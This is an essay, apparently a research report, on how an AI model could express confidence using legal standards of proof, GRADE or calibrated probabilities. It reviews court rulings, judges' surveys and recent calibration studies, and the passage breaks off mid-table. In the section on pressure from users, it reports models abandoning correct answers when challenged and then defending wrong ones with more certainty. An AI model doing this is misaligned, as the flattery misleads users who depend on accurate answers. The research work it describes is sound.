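Suppose one of the two medicines is a painkiller, and the worry is that combining them causes serious bleeding. In the only trial, 1,000 patients took both medicines and 1,000 took only the other medicine. Ten people in each group had a serious bleed. With so few bleeds, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 9 fewer to 9 more serious bleeds per 1,000 patients. All the patients were under 65, and the user is 80. From this, the assistant is 80% sure that the combination is safe, meaning that it causes fewer than 5 extra serious bleeds per 1,000 patients.

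Under GRADE, the evidence starts with a high rating because the trial was randomised. The rating drops one level because the result is imprecise and another because the patients were much younger than the user, so it ends at low. Suppose also that a different painkiller works equally well and has no known interaction. The table shows what the assistant would write.

| System | Resulting sentence |
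|---|---|
| GRADE, certainty of evidence | "Taking both may make little or no difference to serious bleeding." |
| GRADE, recommendation | "Take the other painkiller instead." |
| Legal tiers, labelling version | "There is clear and convincing evidence that these medicines are safe together." |
| Legal tiers, gating version | "They're probably safe together, but ask a pharmacist." |

The label is the worst of the four. It makes one small trial of younger people sound nearly conclusive, and it gives the user no reason to avoid an easily avoidable risk. The gated sentence is sensible, but the user can't tell whether the doubt comes from limited evidence or high stakes.

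The gating version works less well when the user has no other painkiller and would otherwise go untreated. In the earlier calculation, that lowered the threshold from 90% to 75%. At 80%, the assistant would now say flatly that the medicines are safe together, although it has learned nothing new about bleeding. Under GRADE, the wording "may make little or no difference" would stay the same, and only the recommendation would change, probably to a weak one in favour of taking both.

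GRADE has drawbacks too. Someone who reads "may" can't tell that the assistant is 80% sure, and the European Food Safety Authority wants reports to include that kind of information. Guideline panels also take months to produce their ratings, while an assistant often has seconds. It could quote a panel's published rating, but a rating it made up on the spot would be less trustworthy. In this example, the assistant would probably do better to state the 80%, mention the small trial and the patients' ages, and then recommend the other painkiller.

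### An earlier scale built on legal standards

The closest precedent for the proposal is a scale of scientific uncertainty in Charles Weiss's *Scientific Uncertainty and Science-Based Precaution* (2003). Weiss, a former science adviser at the World Bank, was writing about disputes over issues such as climate change, the ozone layer and hormones in beef. People in these disputes invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it.

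The scale has eleven levels, numbered 0 to 10, far more than the three trial tiers. The lowest level means there are no reasonable grounds even for suspicion. The levels above it include reasonable suspicion, probable cause, "clear indication", preponderance of the evidence, "substantial and credible evidence", "clear showing", clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The scale uses legal standards mainly because people have long relied on them to decide when to act on incomplete evidence. Just as the police need less evidence for a stop than for an arrest, a government could begin by monitoring a chemical and ban it only when the evidence was stronger.

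The level describes only the evidence. How much evidence is needed to justify a given measure depends on a person's attitude to risk, and the scheme distinguishes five attitudes. An "environmental absolutist" would act on slight suspicion, while a "scientific absolutist" would wait for something close to proof. The scale therefore leaves the person who has to act to decide how much evidence is enough, as Jeffrey wanted.

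Few people seem to have adopted the scale. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists seven works that cite the paper. Luján and Todt (2011), in *Precaution*, cite it for the lack of agreement about the precautionary principle, not for the scale. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* cites a later paper of his on how intelligence analysts and other professions express uncertainty. The IPCC kept its own vocabulary when it revised its guidance in 2010.

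One likely problem is that the levels come from separate parts of American law. A judge deciding on a search warrant never has to say whether "clear indication" is stronger than probable cause, and most scientists wouldn't know.

### The defence of the legal tiers

People can recognize the name of a legal standard without understanding what it means. This weakens one possible defense of the tiers, that most people have at least heard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas few outside medicine have heard of GRADE. Hilbert thinks non-lawyers are often surprised by how low the civil standard is. Freeland (2015), in *Speaking Science to Law*, warns that words such as "fact", "uncertainty" and "proof" have different meanings in science and law. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Climate Science in Legal Contexts* (2026), a glossary meant to prevent misreadings of science in court, also notes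 that scientific terms often cause confusion when people apply them to legal standards of proof.

A better argument is that each standard of proof comes with a reminder of what is at stake. Traynor notes that the standards depend on whether someone could lose their liberty or only money. The word "likely" carries no such reminder, so a reader may never ask whether likely is good enough. GRADE includes one in its recommendation, but an assistant that borrowed only GRADE's four levels of certainty would lose it.

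Scientists who report findings can also be too strict. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises those who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* argues that such caution is damaging in court, where someone injured by asbestos only has to show that the producer's negligence more likely than not caused the injury. The paper asks the IPCC to use a "more likely than not" category (above 50%) much more widely.

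This is a good reason to report findings that are only 60% probable, but a probability scale can do that too, and the IPCC's optional terms already included "more likely than not". The legal tier adds useful information when the user is asking about a court case. If someone with an asbestos-related disease asks whether they could win a lawsuit, the assistant should tell them that the civil standard is a preponderance of the evidence and that a 60% chance that negligence caused the disease could meet it on that point.

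## Whether the legal tiers can be given agreed numbers

The civil standard is easy to express as a number, because "more likely than not" means above 50%. *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* points out that proof beyond a reasonable doubt is much harder to convert. The 75% and 90% in the medicine and fraud examples have no official standing, and a judge who gives jurors a figure risks having the conviction overturned. A developer who builds the tiers into an AI assistant still has to choose figures. Some, but not all, of the courts' reasons for avoiding numbers would also apply to the assistant.

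### Tribe and his critics

Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, made the best-known case against numbers. He was responding to a proposal by Finkelstein and Fairley that jurors use Bayes' theorem to combine statistical evidence with the other evidence. A juror who did this might arrive at a 95% chance of guilt and, by voting to convict, would be telling the defendant that a one-in-twenty risk of punishing an innocent man was acceptable. Tribe thought a legal system should avoid announcing this, even though everyone knows that some verdicts are wrong. He saw a great difference between a system whose jurors try to convict only when they are sure, and still convict perhaps one innocent person in a hundred, and a system that tells jurors to aim for a 1% error rate.

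He also worried about the presumption of innocence. A juror who has to put a figure on guilt early in the trial can't suspend judgment until the defence has finished. And figures can impress people who can't check them. In a California robbery case, a prosecutor assumed probabilities for six features of the robbers and their car, multiplied them, and told the jury that a random couple had one chance in twelve million of matching. He had no data for any of the six, and he treated them as independent, although men with beards often have moustaches too. The state's highest court threw out the conviction in 1968.

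Tribe's article started a long argument, which *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) summarises. One critic replied that mathematics forces people to think precisely. Harry Saunders argued in 2005 that equal protection of the law requires a number, because two juries that hear the same facts can reach different verdicts just by reading the standard differently. When he surveyed 130 college-educated business professionals, their figures for reasonable doubt ranged from 50% to 99.9%. Pi and colleagues have a similar worry, and point out that courts quote numerical ratios of errors but refuse to define the standard itself.

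Tribe's approach keeps a court from announcing the risk of a wrongful conviction, but doesn't reduce it. A defendant whose jurors would convict when 60% sure of guilt is worse off than one whose jurors would need to be 95% sure, and neither defendant can find out which kind of jury they have.

### Judges who tried numbers, and judges who refused

Judge Jack Weinstein, of the federal trial court in Brooklyn, was more willing than most to use figures. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a case about the proof needed at a sentencing hearing, he asked the ten judges of his district what the standards meant as percentages. *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) reprints their answers. Nine gave figures for reasonable doubt, from 76% to 95%, and the tenth could not put a number on it. One judge put "clear, unequivocal and convincing", a variant of the middle tier, at 90% and reasonable doubt at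 85%, which reverses their official order. Weinstein thought such variation was one reason to set a high standard in criminal cases, because some people will always apply a lower one. In 2005 he defended using a percentage to make decisions more uniform, but admitted that any particular figure would be "somewhat arbitrary".

Judge Richard Posner took the same answers as a warning against defining reasonable doubt with a percentage. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Andrea Hall and Richard Magnant* (1988), a cocaine case, the trial judge had told the jury that a reasonable doubt is a "fair doubt". The appeals court upheld the convictions but advised judges not to define the term. Posner agreed in a separate opinion, where he called 76% "ridiculously low" and calculated that if prosecutors did no screening, 24 of every 100 people convicted at that standard might be innocent.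 This overstates the danger, because 76% would be the minimum probability of guilt for a conviction, and many convicted defendants would be well above it.

Posner's better argument is that nobody can check a juror's estimate. He wrote that in most cases the estimate "would float free of check and context". He accepted that numbers are useful in gambling and scientific research, where people can often find out how their estimates turned out.

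He also suggested that jurors may understand "beyond a reasonable doubt" better than any other legal term. But in Wyoming, which leaves the phrase undefined, a study of people who had served on juries found that nearly a third thought the defendant had to persuade them of his innocence once the state had offered some evidence. In *Definite Convictions*, Buisman (2024) criticises the Seventh Circuit for turning its advice against defining the phrase into a firm ban, which it made explicit in a 2023 case. He cites a growing body of psychological research which finds that leaving the phrase undefined lets juries convict with too little certainty.

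*Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously* describes the historian James Whitman's account, in which the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" originally reassured Christian jurors that they could convict without risking damnation. It may therefore not have begun as a measure of certainty. Posner disputes Whitman's history.

In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the Supreme Court of Nevada reversed a defendant's convictions partly because the trial judge had put numbers on the standards of proof. During jury selection, the judge said that on a scale from zero to ten, the civil standard was just over five and reasonable doubt about seven and a half. The Supreme Court called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and said that putting a number on it could lower the prosecution's burden. It also relied on a second instruction that departed from the statutory definition of reasonable doubt, the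 only one Nevada law allows.

Other judges put "clear and convincing" at roughly seven and a half out of ten, so the jurors may have convicted McCullough on the middle tier. A judge can make the same mistake without using a number. In *Collins v. State* (1995), the Supreme Court of Nevada reversed another man's convictions after a judge told prospective jurors that reasonable doubt was "almost equal to clear and convincing". In McCullough's case, the low number was probably as much of a problem as the use of a number at all.

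The hardest case is *In re As.H* (2004), from the District of Columbia Court of Appeals. The only evidence that a sixteen-year-old had taken part in a night-time robbery was the victim's identification of him, first from a photograph almost a month later and then in court. On a scale of one to ten, she put her certainty at "seven or eight". The trial judge found him guilty, but the appeals court reversed, two to one. The majority treated her answer as a 20% to 30% chance that he was innocent. It cited a survey as showing that very few judges would convict at an 80% chance of guilt and none at 70%.

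The majority relied on a second-hand summary of the survey, and the full results in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) differ from the majority's account. Of the 347 judges who said how probable guilt would have to be before they convicted, 108 (31%) gave a figure of 80% or less, including 27 (8%) who gave 70% or less.

Judge Michael Farrell, who dissented, called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". Two equally convinced people may choose different numbers, and one person may choose different numbers at different moments. The victim had also said that she was "very certain", and perhaps she thought that anything above an eight would mean mathematical certainty. If she had said 85%, she would have matched the standard that four of Weinstein's colleagues gave. The majority agreed that reasonable doubt is hard to quantify, but held that the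 only identifying witness had expressed too much doubt.

Farrell's argument is stronger against putting a number on the evidence than against putting one on the standard. The witness's "seven or eight" described how sure she felt, and the chance that she was right could have been higher or lower. A court that had agreed on exactly 90% for reasonable doubt would still have had to work out that chance.

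### What judges and jurors say the tiers mean

The averages of about 55%, 75% and 90% come from McCauliff's survey. She sent a questionnaire to all federal judges, and 195 filled it in. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* asked similar questions of 124 judges, all but three from state courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The table gives the average answers and, for the latest survey, the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average.

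| Standard | Simon and Mahan | McCauliff | *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | Standard deviation, latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Not asked | 29.6% | 42.1% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | Not asked | 44.5% | 49.7% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance | 61% | 55.3% | 54.4% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing | Not asked | 75.0% | 73.4% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 89% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

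The averages for the trial tiers have changed little in about forty years, except that the figure for preponderance has fallen. The three groups of judges weren't random samples, but it would be a strange coincidence if they all averaged so close to 90% by chance. In the latest survey, judges' answers barely varied with whether they were elected or appointed, or with how long they had served.

Individual judges still disagree on the number, and small gaps near the top of the scale matter more than they seem to. A judge who would convict at an 80% probability of guilt treats a wrongful conviction as four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, while one who needs 95% treats it as nineteen times as bad.

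Judges agree much less on numbers for reasonable suspicion and probable cause than on numbers for the trial tiers. In the latest survey, the average for probable cause was within five points of preponderance, although the law doesn't require an officer's belief to be more likely true than false. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* concludes that judges were conflating the two, perhaps because of the word "probable". Because their numbers vary so widely, judges could also disagree about whether the same search was legal.

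Some of the disagreement arises because judges have trouble with percentages. McCauliff asked separately about "more probable than not", which is the definition of preponderance, and the average answer was almost three points lower than for preponderance itself. Ten of the 174 judges who answered put "more probable than not" below 50%, which contradicts its plain meaning. Twenty-one put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 100%. One of them explained that proof beyond a reasonable doubt leaves zero reasonable doubt. That judge was describing whether any reasonable doubt remains, which isn't really a probability of guilt.

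Laypeople see much less difference between the tiers than judges do. Simon and Mahan also questioned 69 people on jury duty in Illinois. On average, the jurors wanted 79% certainty for a criminal conviction and 77% for a civil verdict. Their medians were further apart, at 86% and 75%, but still much closer than the judges' figures of 88% and 54%. Jurors also wanted more certainty for murder than for petty theft (86% against 74% on average), although the law sets one standard for both. If an assistant used the judges' figures and told users that a claim met the preponderance standard, many might overestimate its probability by twenty points.

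### Thresholds inferred from verdicts

People may not act on the figure they give in a survey. Simon and Mahan played a recorded homicide trial to their jurors and asked each one for a verdict and an estimate of the probability that the defendant had done it. If jurors convict only when their estimate reaches their own threshold, the average estimate among those who convict can't be lower than their average threshold.

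Jurors who voted guilty put the probability of guilt at 78% on average if they gave the verdict first, and at 68% if they gave the probability first. Their real thresholds were therefore no higher than these averages, and probably lower. But only about nineteen jurors in the first group and twelve in the second voted guilty. Jurors who vote guilty also aren't typical of all jurors, because people with low thresholds are more likely to convict.

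The order of the questions seemed to change the verdicts. Before deliberating, 51% of jurors voted guilty when they gave the verdict first, but 38% did when they gave the probability first. Among 88 students, the share fell from 20% to 9%. Simon and Mahan hadn't expected this, and suggested that estimating a probability makes people more cautious. If so, asking for a number doesn't simply reveal an existing threshold.

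Another indirect method is to ask how good or bad each possible verdict would be and calculate the threshold from the answers. In Tribe's example, a juror rates convicting the guilty at 1, acquitting the innocent at 2/3, acquitting the guilty at 1/2 and convicting the innocent at 0. The juror should then convict if the probability of guilt is above 4/7, or about 57%. The ratings are invented but don't look outlandish, yet few people would accept 57% as proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

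### What definitions do to verdicts

In 1985, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested whether definitions of the standards of proof affect the verdicts of student mock jurors. Legal definitions of varying strictness did not change the verdicts. When they defined the standards as 51%, 71% and 91%, the higher figures led to fewer findings against the defendant. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a later review of this research, reports that definitions combining the number with the legal wording also had this effect.

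The review attributes the effect to the scale from 0 to 100%. A juror who hears "71%" can see how far it is from either end, but one who hears "clear and convincing evidence" may not know that a higher standard exists. McCauliff describes a civil trial in which the jurors came back to ask whether they should apply "beyond the shadow of a doubt". She suggests explaining each civil standard by comparing it with the others.

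Verbal definitions sometimes make a difference. In a 1976 experiment with 645 students, Norbert Kerr and colleagues told some that a reasonable doubt was essentially any doubt and others that it had to be a substantial one. Those who heard "any doubt" were the least likely to convict. Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick (1996) also found that the wording of reasonable doubt instructions influenced 480 adults on six-person mock juries, who put the prosecution's burden at only 61%. "Any doubt" and "substantial doubt" are ordinary words with plainly different meanings, an advantage that the official wording of the three tiers seems to lack.

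### Numbers that a developer can stipulate

A developer has more freedom to set a figure than a court, which would be putting a number on "reasonable doubt", a phrase with a long history and a constitutional role. A developer can write 90% into a model's instructions, and the same figure then applies to every user. That would answer Saunders's complaint about unequal treatment, at least within one company's products. The choice would still be somewhat arbitrary, as Weinstein admitted. Judges' answers about trials provide a starting point, but the consequences of an assistant's errors may justify different figures.

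Tribe's main objection is much weaker when an assistant isn't accusing anyone. Nobody is wronged when an assistant accepts a one-in-twenty risk of getting a date wrong, and publishing that risk would help users decide what to check. Tribe limited this argument to criminal trials, and perhaps to serious ones. He was also somewhat more hopeful about using mathematics to design rules than to decide cases, and setting a threshold for an assistant is closer to designing a rule.

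The objection applies when an assistant is 91% sure that a named person committed fraud and says so flatly. Tribe argued that convicting an innocent man is worse if his guilt seemed only fairly likely than if it seemed virtually certain. If the same is true of accusations, the ratio of harms from the two errors is higher for doubtful accusations, so using one ratio for all of them is too lenient near the threshold. This matters much less for the two medicines, since a patient who bleeds is harmed just as badly however sure the assistant was.

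Posner's objection applies only to some claims. A developer can collect thousands of claims to which a model assigned 90% confidence and count how many were true, which no court can do with a juror. This works for dates and for drug interactions that researchers have studied, but it works badly for accusations that no investigation ever settles, which are among the claims that most need a high standard.

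Allen and Elliott-Smith (2026), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Doesn't Exist*, question the search for a fixed level of proof. They argue that the standard varies with the whole criminal process that produces it and can't be known apart from that process. For example, plea bargains and decisions not to prosecute affect what share of defendants at trial are guilty, and rules of evidence differ from place to place.

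A stipulated 90% threshold isn't vague in that way, but how many errors it lets through also depends on the rest of the system. If a developer sent the easy questions to a cheaper model and left the assistant with the harder ones, the share of the assistant's flat assertions that are false might rise from 1% to 8%, even though the threshold hadn't changed.

Farrell's objection applies in full. A developer can set the highest tier at 90%, but that doesn't make a model's "90%" meaningful. If the model produces its figures as loosely as people choose a number from one to ten, a precise threshold won't make its unhedged statements more reliable.

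### What the legal names would add

In the gating version, a developer could call the thresholds low, medium and high instead of using the legal names, and users would never see the difference. The legal names could still matter if they changed how the model behaved. The U.S. Supreme Court has assumed something like this about people, expecting a higher standard to "impress the factfinder with the importance of the decision". McCauliff objects that a higher standard can do this only if the fact-finder understands it.

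In the labelling version, users see the legal names, which can mislead them. Posner thought that reasonable doubt requires jurors to be certain, as far as a trial allows. A reader who agreed with him would take a claim labelled "beyond a reasonable doubt" as much firmer than 91%. Printing the figure beside the name would prevent most of this, but the name would then add little. Using more legal names would probably cause more confusion. McCauliff's judges gave similar figures to several of her nine phrases, and she concluded that the growing number of standards confuses the people who apply them. This is a further argument against a scale with as many levels as Weiss's.

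The definitions of the legal standards may be more useful than their names. Courts in the District of Columbia tell jurors that a reasonable doubt is "a doubt for which you have a reason", based on the evidence or the lack of it. Under a model instruction that Posner quotes, jurors must acquit if they see "a real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. A developer could have an assistant look for a reason to doubt a serious claim before stating it without qualification, and tell the user what it finds.

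For the two medicines, the assistant would find that the only trial included nobody over 65. All it knows about the broker is that she works for a fraudulent firm, and it would find nothing to show that she isn't one of the five who took no part in the fraud. That is a reason to withhold an accusation that a 90% threshold would allow.

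## Whether models can judge how well supported their claims are

Judge Farrell's doubt about the witness's "seven or eight" also applies to a language model's "90%", but researchers can test the model on questions with known answers. If claims the model rates at 90% are true only 80% of the time, the labelling version of the proposal puts them in the wrong tier, and the gating version lets through claims it should have stopped.

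### Four ways to estimate confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. For example, it might answer that two medicines are safe together and add a number, such as 80%. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that this method can be used with any model, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders can't see. But the model generates the number the same way it generates other text, so it may write "90%" because people often do.

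A second method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If eight answers out of ten are "safe", the estimate is 80%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it every time.

A third method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability the model gives to "true" as its next word. This usually makes more sense than using the probability of the answer's words, because a model may split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "safe" and "no known interaction".

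The fourth is a probe, a small program trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Training one requires access to the model's internals and a large set of answers already marked right or wrong. The probe may also fail on kinds of questions missing from that set.

These estimates don't always behave like probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared stated percentages, confidence expressed in words and the probability the model assigned to "true" on multiple-choice questions with four options. Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user proposed the answers, and from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. An assistant that relied on such figures could judge that two incompatible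 answers both meet the preponderance standard.

How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, but in only 14% when it used words. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that revised prompts improved the calibration of every GPT, Claude and Gemini model tested when the task was to judge whether a text was faithful to its source.

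### Calibration error

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting claims into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were true. Expected calibration error is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |share true − average confidence|.

Suppose an assistant makes 200 claims at three levels of confidence.

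| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points | 0 |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points | 2.5 |
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 points | 5 |

The first assistant's calibration error is 7.5 points. Suppose a second assistant assigns 75% confidence to each of the 200 claims. Its calibration error is zero because 150 of the claims are true, but its confidence scores don't help identify the 50 false ones.

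A different measure, AUROC, captures how well an assistant's confidence separates true claims from false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half. The first assistant scores 0.65, and the second scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

A developer with these results could correct the first assistant by replacing 95% with 85% and 80% with 70%. This would remove its false certainty and reduce its calibration error to zero, but its AUROC would stay at 0.65. The developer still couldn't tell which claims deserve the highest tier, and a gate at 90% would stop all 200 because none would reach that level.

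A recent test in mathematics shows how much the two measures can differ. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or incorrectly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate for these was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. Its AUROC was still 0.714, as it settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more and five of the other 70. Its estimates were far too high, but they would have helped a mathematician decide which problems to try first.

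Those were predictions about work the model had not yet done, which is probably harder than judging a finished answer.

### Results on recent models

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could assess their own knowledge reasonably well when asked directly. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises later work, which found that this ability weakened on unfamiliar material and that stated confidence only loosely matched the model's internal probabilities.

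In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, while 79% of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

One of the six sets isolated the effect of difficulty. Each model had to guess the age at which someone would die, given their sex and current age, and state how likely the guess was to be correct within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within twenty years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence matched the true probability much more closely in the five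 models that reason at length before answering, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the rest.

Some newer models judge their own accuracy well. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. But five models scored worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was a recent release.

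High confidence is much less informative if a model reports it for nearly every decision. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, asked OpenAI's gpt-6-sol to find errors in 9,852 texts. The model reported confidence of at least 90% in 88% of its decisions, and these included 69% of its wrong decisions. They were therefore only about a fifth less likely to be wrong than its decisions overall.

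Liu and colleagues also tested five "decision models", which return a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. The set of texts accounted for 58% of the variation in how overconfident these models were, and the choice of model for 15%. A developer therefore can't measure calibration once and apply the result to every subject.

### When none of the answers is right

A harder test is whether a model's confidence falls when none of the candidate answers is correct. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tried this with legal citations. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the description of what that case decided (the "holding") removed. The model had to choose the missing holding from five candidates. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer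 was a sixth option, "none of these". Six ordinary language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

The main test didn't collect these models' confidence, but a pilot with 1,000 questions did. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, chose a holding in 60% of the questions that had no correct holding. Its stated confidence in those wrong choices averaged 91%. If proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires 90% confidence, that average would meet the standard. Luna's calibration error was 0.29, while two decision models scored 0.07 and 0.08 on the same questions.

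Luna may have been reporting how much better its choice was than the other candidates. The same problem arises when a court picks the best of several explanations, since the best one may still be false. An assistant faces a similar problem when it searches for a source and finds only ones that come close to matching.

Luna's confidence was somewhat informative, since rejecting every answer below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong choices. However, a developer would need questions with known answers to find a cut-off that works. The pilot used one inexpensive model and an artificial kind of gap, so the 60% shouldn't be taken as a general error rate.

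Checking one model's answers against another's can reduce errors. Demir accepted the answers of Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a decision model from Perplexity chose the same option. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%. But 12.7% of questions, up from 3.0%, went to a person for review even though the right holding was among the options.

Demir also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 questions with known answers, and the model's calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.023. Its probabilities then closely matched its accuracy on average, but it still chose a holding in 38.1% of the questions where the correct one was missing.

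### Stronger and weaker evidence

An assistant that applies standards of proof should also become more confident when its evidence improves. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this on two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. For science questions, they wrote pairs of supporting passages that both contained the right answer but differed in quality. Some pairs contrasted a respected source with an anonymous post. Others contrasted detailed evidence with vague evidence, recent findings with old ones, or a controlled experiment with an eyewitness account.

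Stronger evidence raised the models' stated confidence and the agreement among their repeated answers. It did not consistently raise the probability they assigned to the words in their answers, so a developer who relied on that probability could miss the difference between a respected source and an anonymous post.

Accuracy didn't always rise with confidence. In some comparisons, the models stated more confidence when given a more credible source or a more specific passage, even though their answers were less accurate. Confidence and accuracy did rise together for recent findings and experiments. The models seem to have responded to signs of quality, as a grader of evidence should, but those signs didn't reliably predict whether an answer would be right.

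GPT-4o stayed overconfident when given poor evidence. Without any passage, it stated 92.5% confidence on the science questions and got 73% right. When Kim and colleagues gave it passages that contradicted the correct answer, its confidence fell only to 87.5%, while its accuracy fell to 67.5%. With passages about a different question, it was 86.1% confident and 70% accurate. Its average confidence was well above the 75% used here for clear and convincing evidence in all three cases, but its accuracy was below 75%. These results come from just 200 questions, and newer models may do better.

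### Pressure from users and authorities

A user who replies "I think that's wrong" has usually given very little new evidence, so the assistant's confidence in its answer should barely change. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how often models change their answers when challenged. They first asked GPT-5.4 each question 50 times to see whether its answers were consistent. Then, in a new conversation, they let it answer and suggested a wrong alternative.

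| Subject | Switched when all 50 answers had agreed | Switched when they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Agreement across an assistant's repeated answers to the same question predicted how well it resisted pressure to change its answer in economics and business, but hardly at all in diagnosis. Even an assistant that gives the same answer every time may change it when a user objects.

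Guo and colleagues also found that models yielded more often when the user seemed to be an expert. This may be reasonable, since a pharmacist's opinion about two medicines is evidence. But an assistant usually can't check that the user is a pharmacist, and models can yield to a bare assertion. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that they yielded 57.9% of the time when the user just stated a wrong answer and 45.1% of the time when the user appealed to authority. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, acting as a tutor, yielded to authority or social pressure in roughly 16% to 19% of cases, however confident the pupil seemed.

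When a model changes its answer under pressure, its stated confidence can shift to the new answer. *PARROT* (2025) found that GPT-4, a much older model, often adopted a wrong answer that someone pressed on it and then defended it with increased certainty. A tier based on that confidence would make the wrong answer look better supported after the pressure than before. A developer could avoid this by estimating confidence in a separate run that includes the facts the user supplied, such as their age and prescriptions, but leaves out their opinion of the answer.

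A false document may mislead a model more easily than a user can. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, asked models how one European Union law affects another. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly with no documents and 97.5% with the correct documents. With documents altered to mislead it, for example by changing dates or exceptions, it answered 14.0% correctly, although the instructions allowed it to disregard misleading material.

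Accuracy on the medical questions fell similarly, from 89.7% with sound passages to 18.8% with altered ones. Molfetta and colleagues measured accuracy, not stated confidence, and a careful lawyer might also trust a well-forged statute. Still, a model's estimate that a claim follows from a document is little evidence that the document is genuine.

### Single claims in long answers

A tiered scheme needs an estimate for each claim, because readers can't tell from a single figure for a whole page which of its forty claims to check. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on long tasks where every part has one correct value, such as multiplying two matrices. If one entry should be 135 and the model writes −135, that entry is wrong regardless of the rest of the answer.

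The models' confidence often failed to separate right entries from wrong ones, though it worked better for whole lines. Confidence also looks better when researchers pool many answers, because a model may be more confident on easy tasks than on hard ones even if its confidence doesn't show where the mistakes are in either. Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking right entries above wrong ones.

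Matrix entries differ from sentences about medicines, and Amit and colleagues mostly measured confidence from word probabilities. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) split ordinary answers into separate claims, then combined agreement across repeated answers with the model's own checks. After adjustment against known answers, the method reduced calibration error on factual questions for models up to GPT-4o. It failed on questions with false premises, such as why a harmless food is poisonous. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to train a model to divide its reasoning into claims and attach a probability to each.

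### Telling 90% from 99%

Claims that are 90% likely to be true are false ten times as often as claims that are 99% likely, but few tests have enough answers near the top of the scale to tell the two apart. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a small audit from the company Toryx, tested models partly on reading values from images of charts and tables. The table shows the audit's result for GPT-5.6 Sol beside two others.

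| Model and task | Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reading charts (Sánchez) | Average 97.9% | 102 | 97.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna as a decision model, finding errors (Liu and colleagues) | 90% or more | About 65% of its decisions | 77% |
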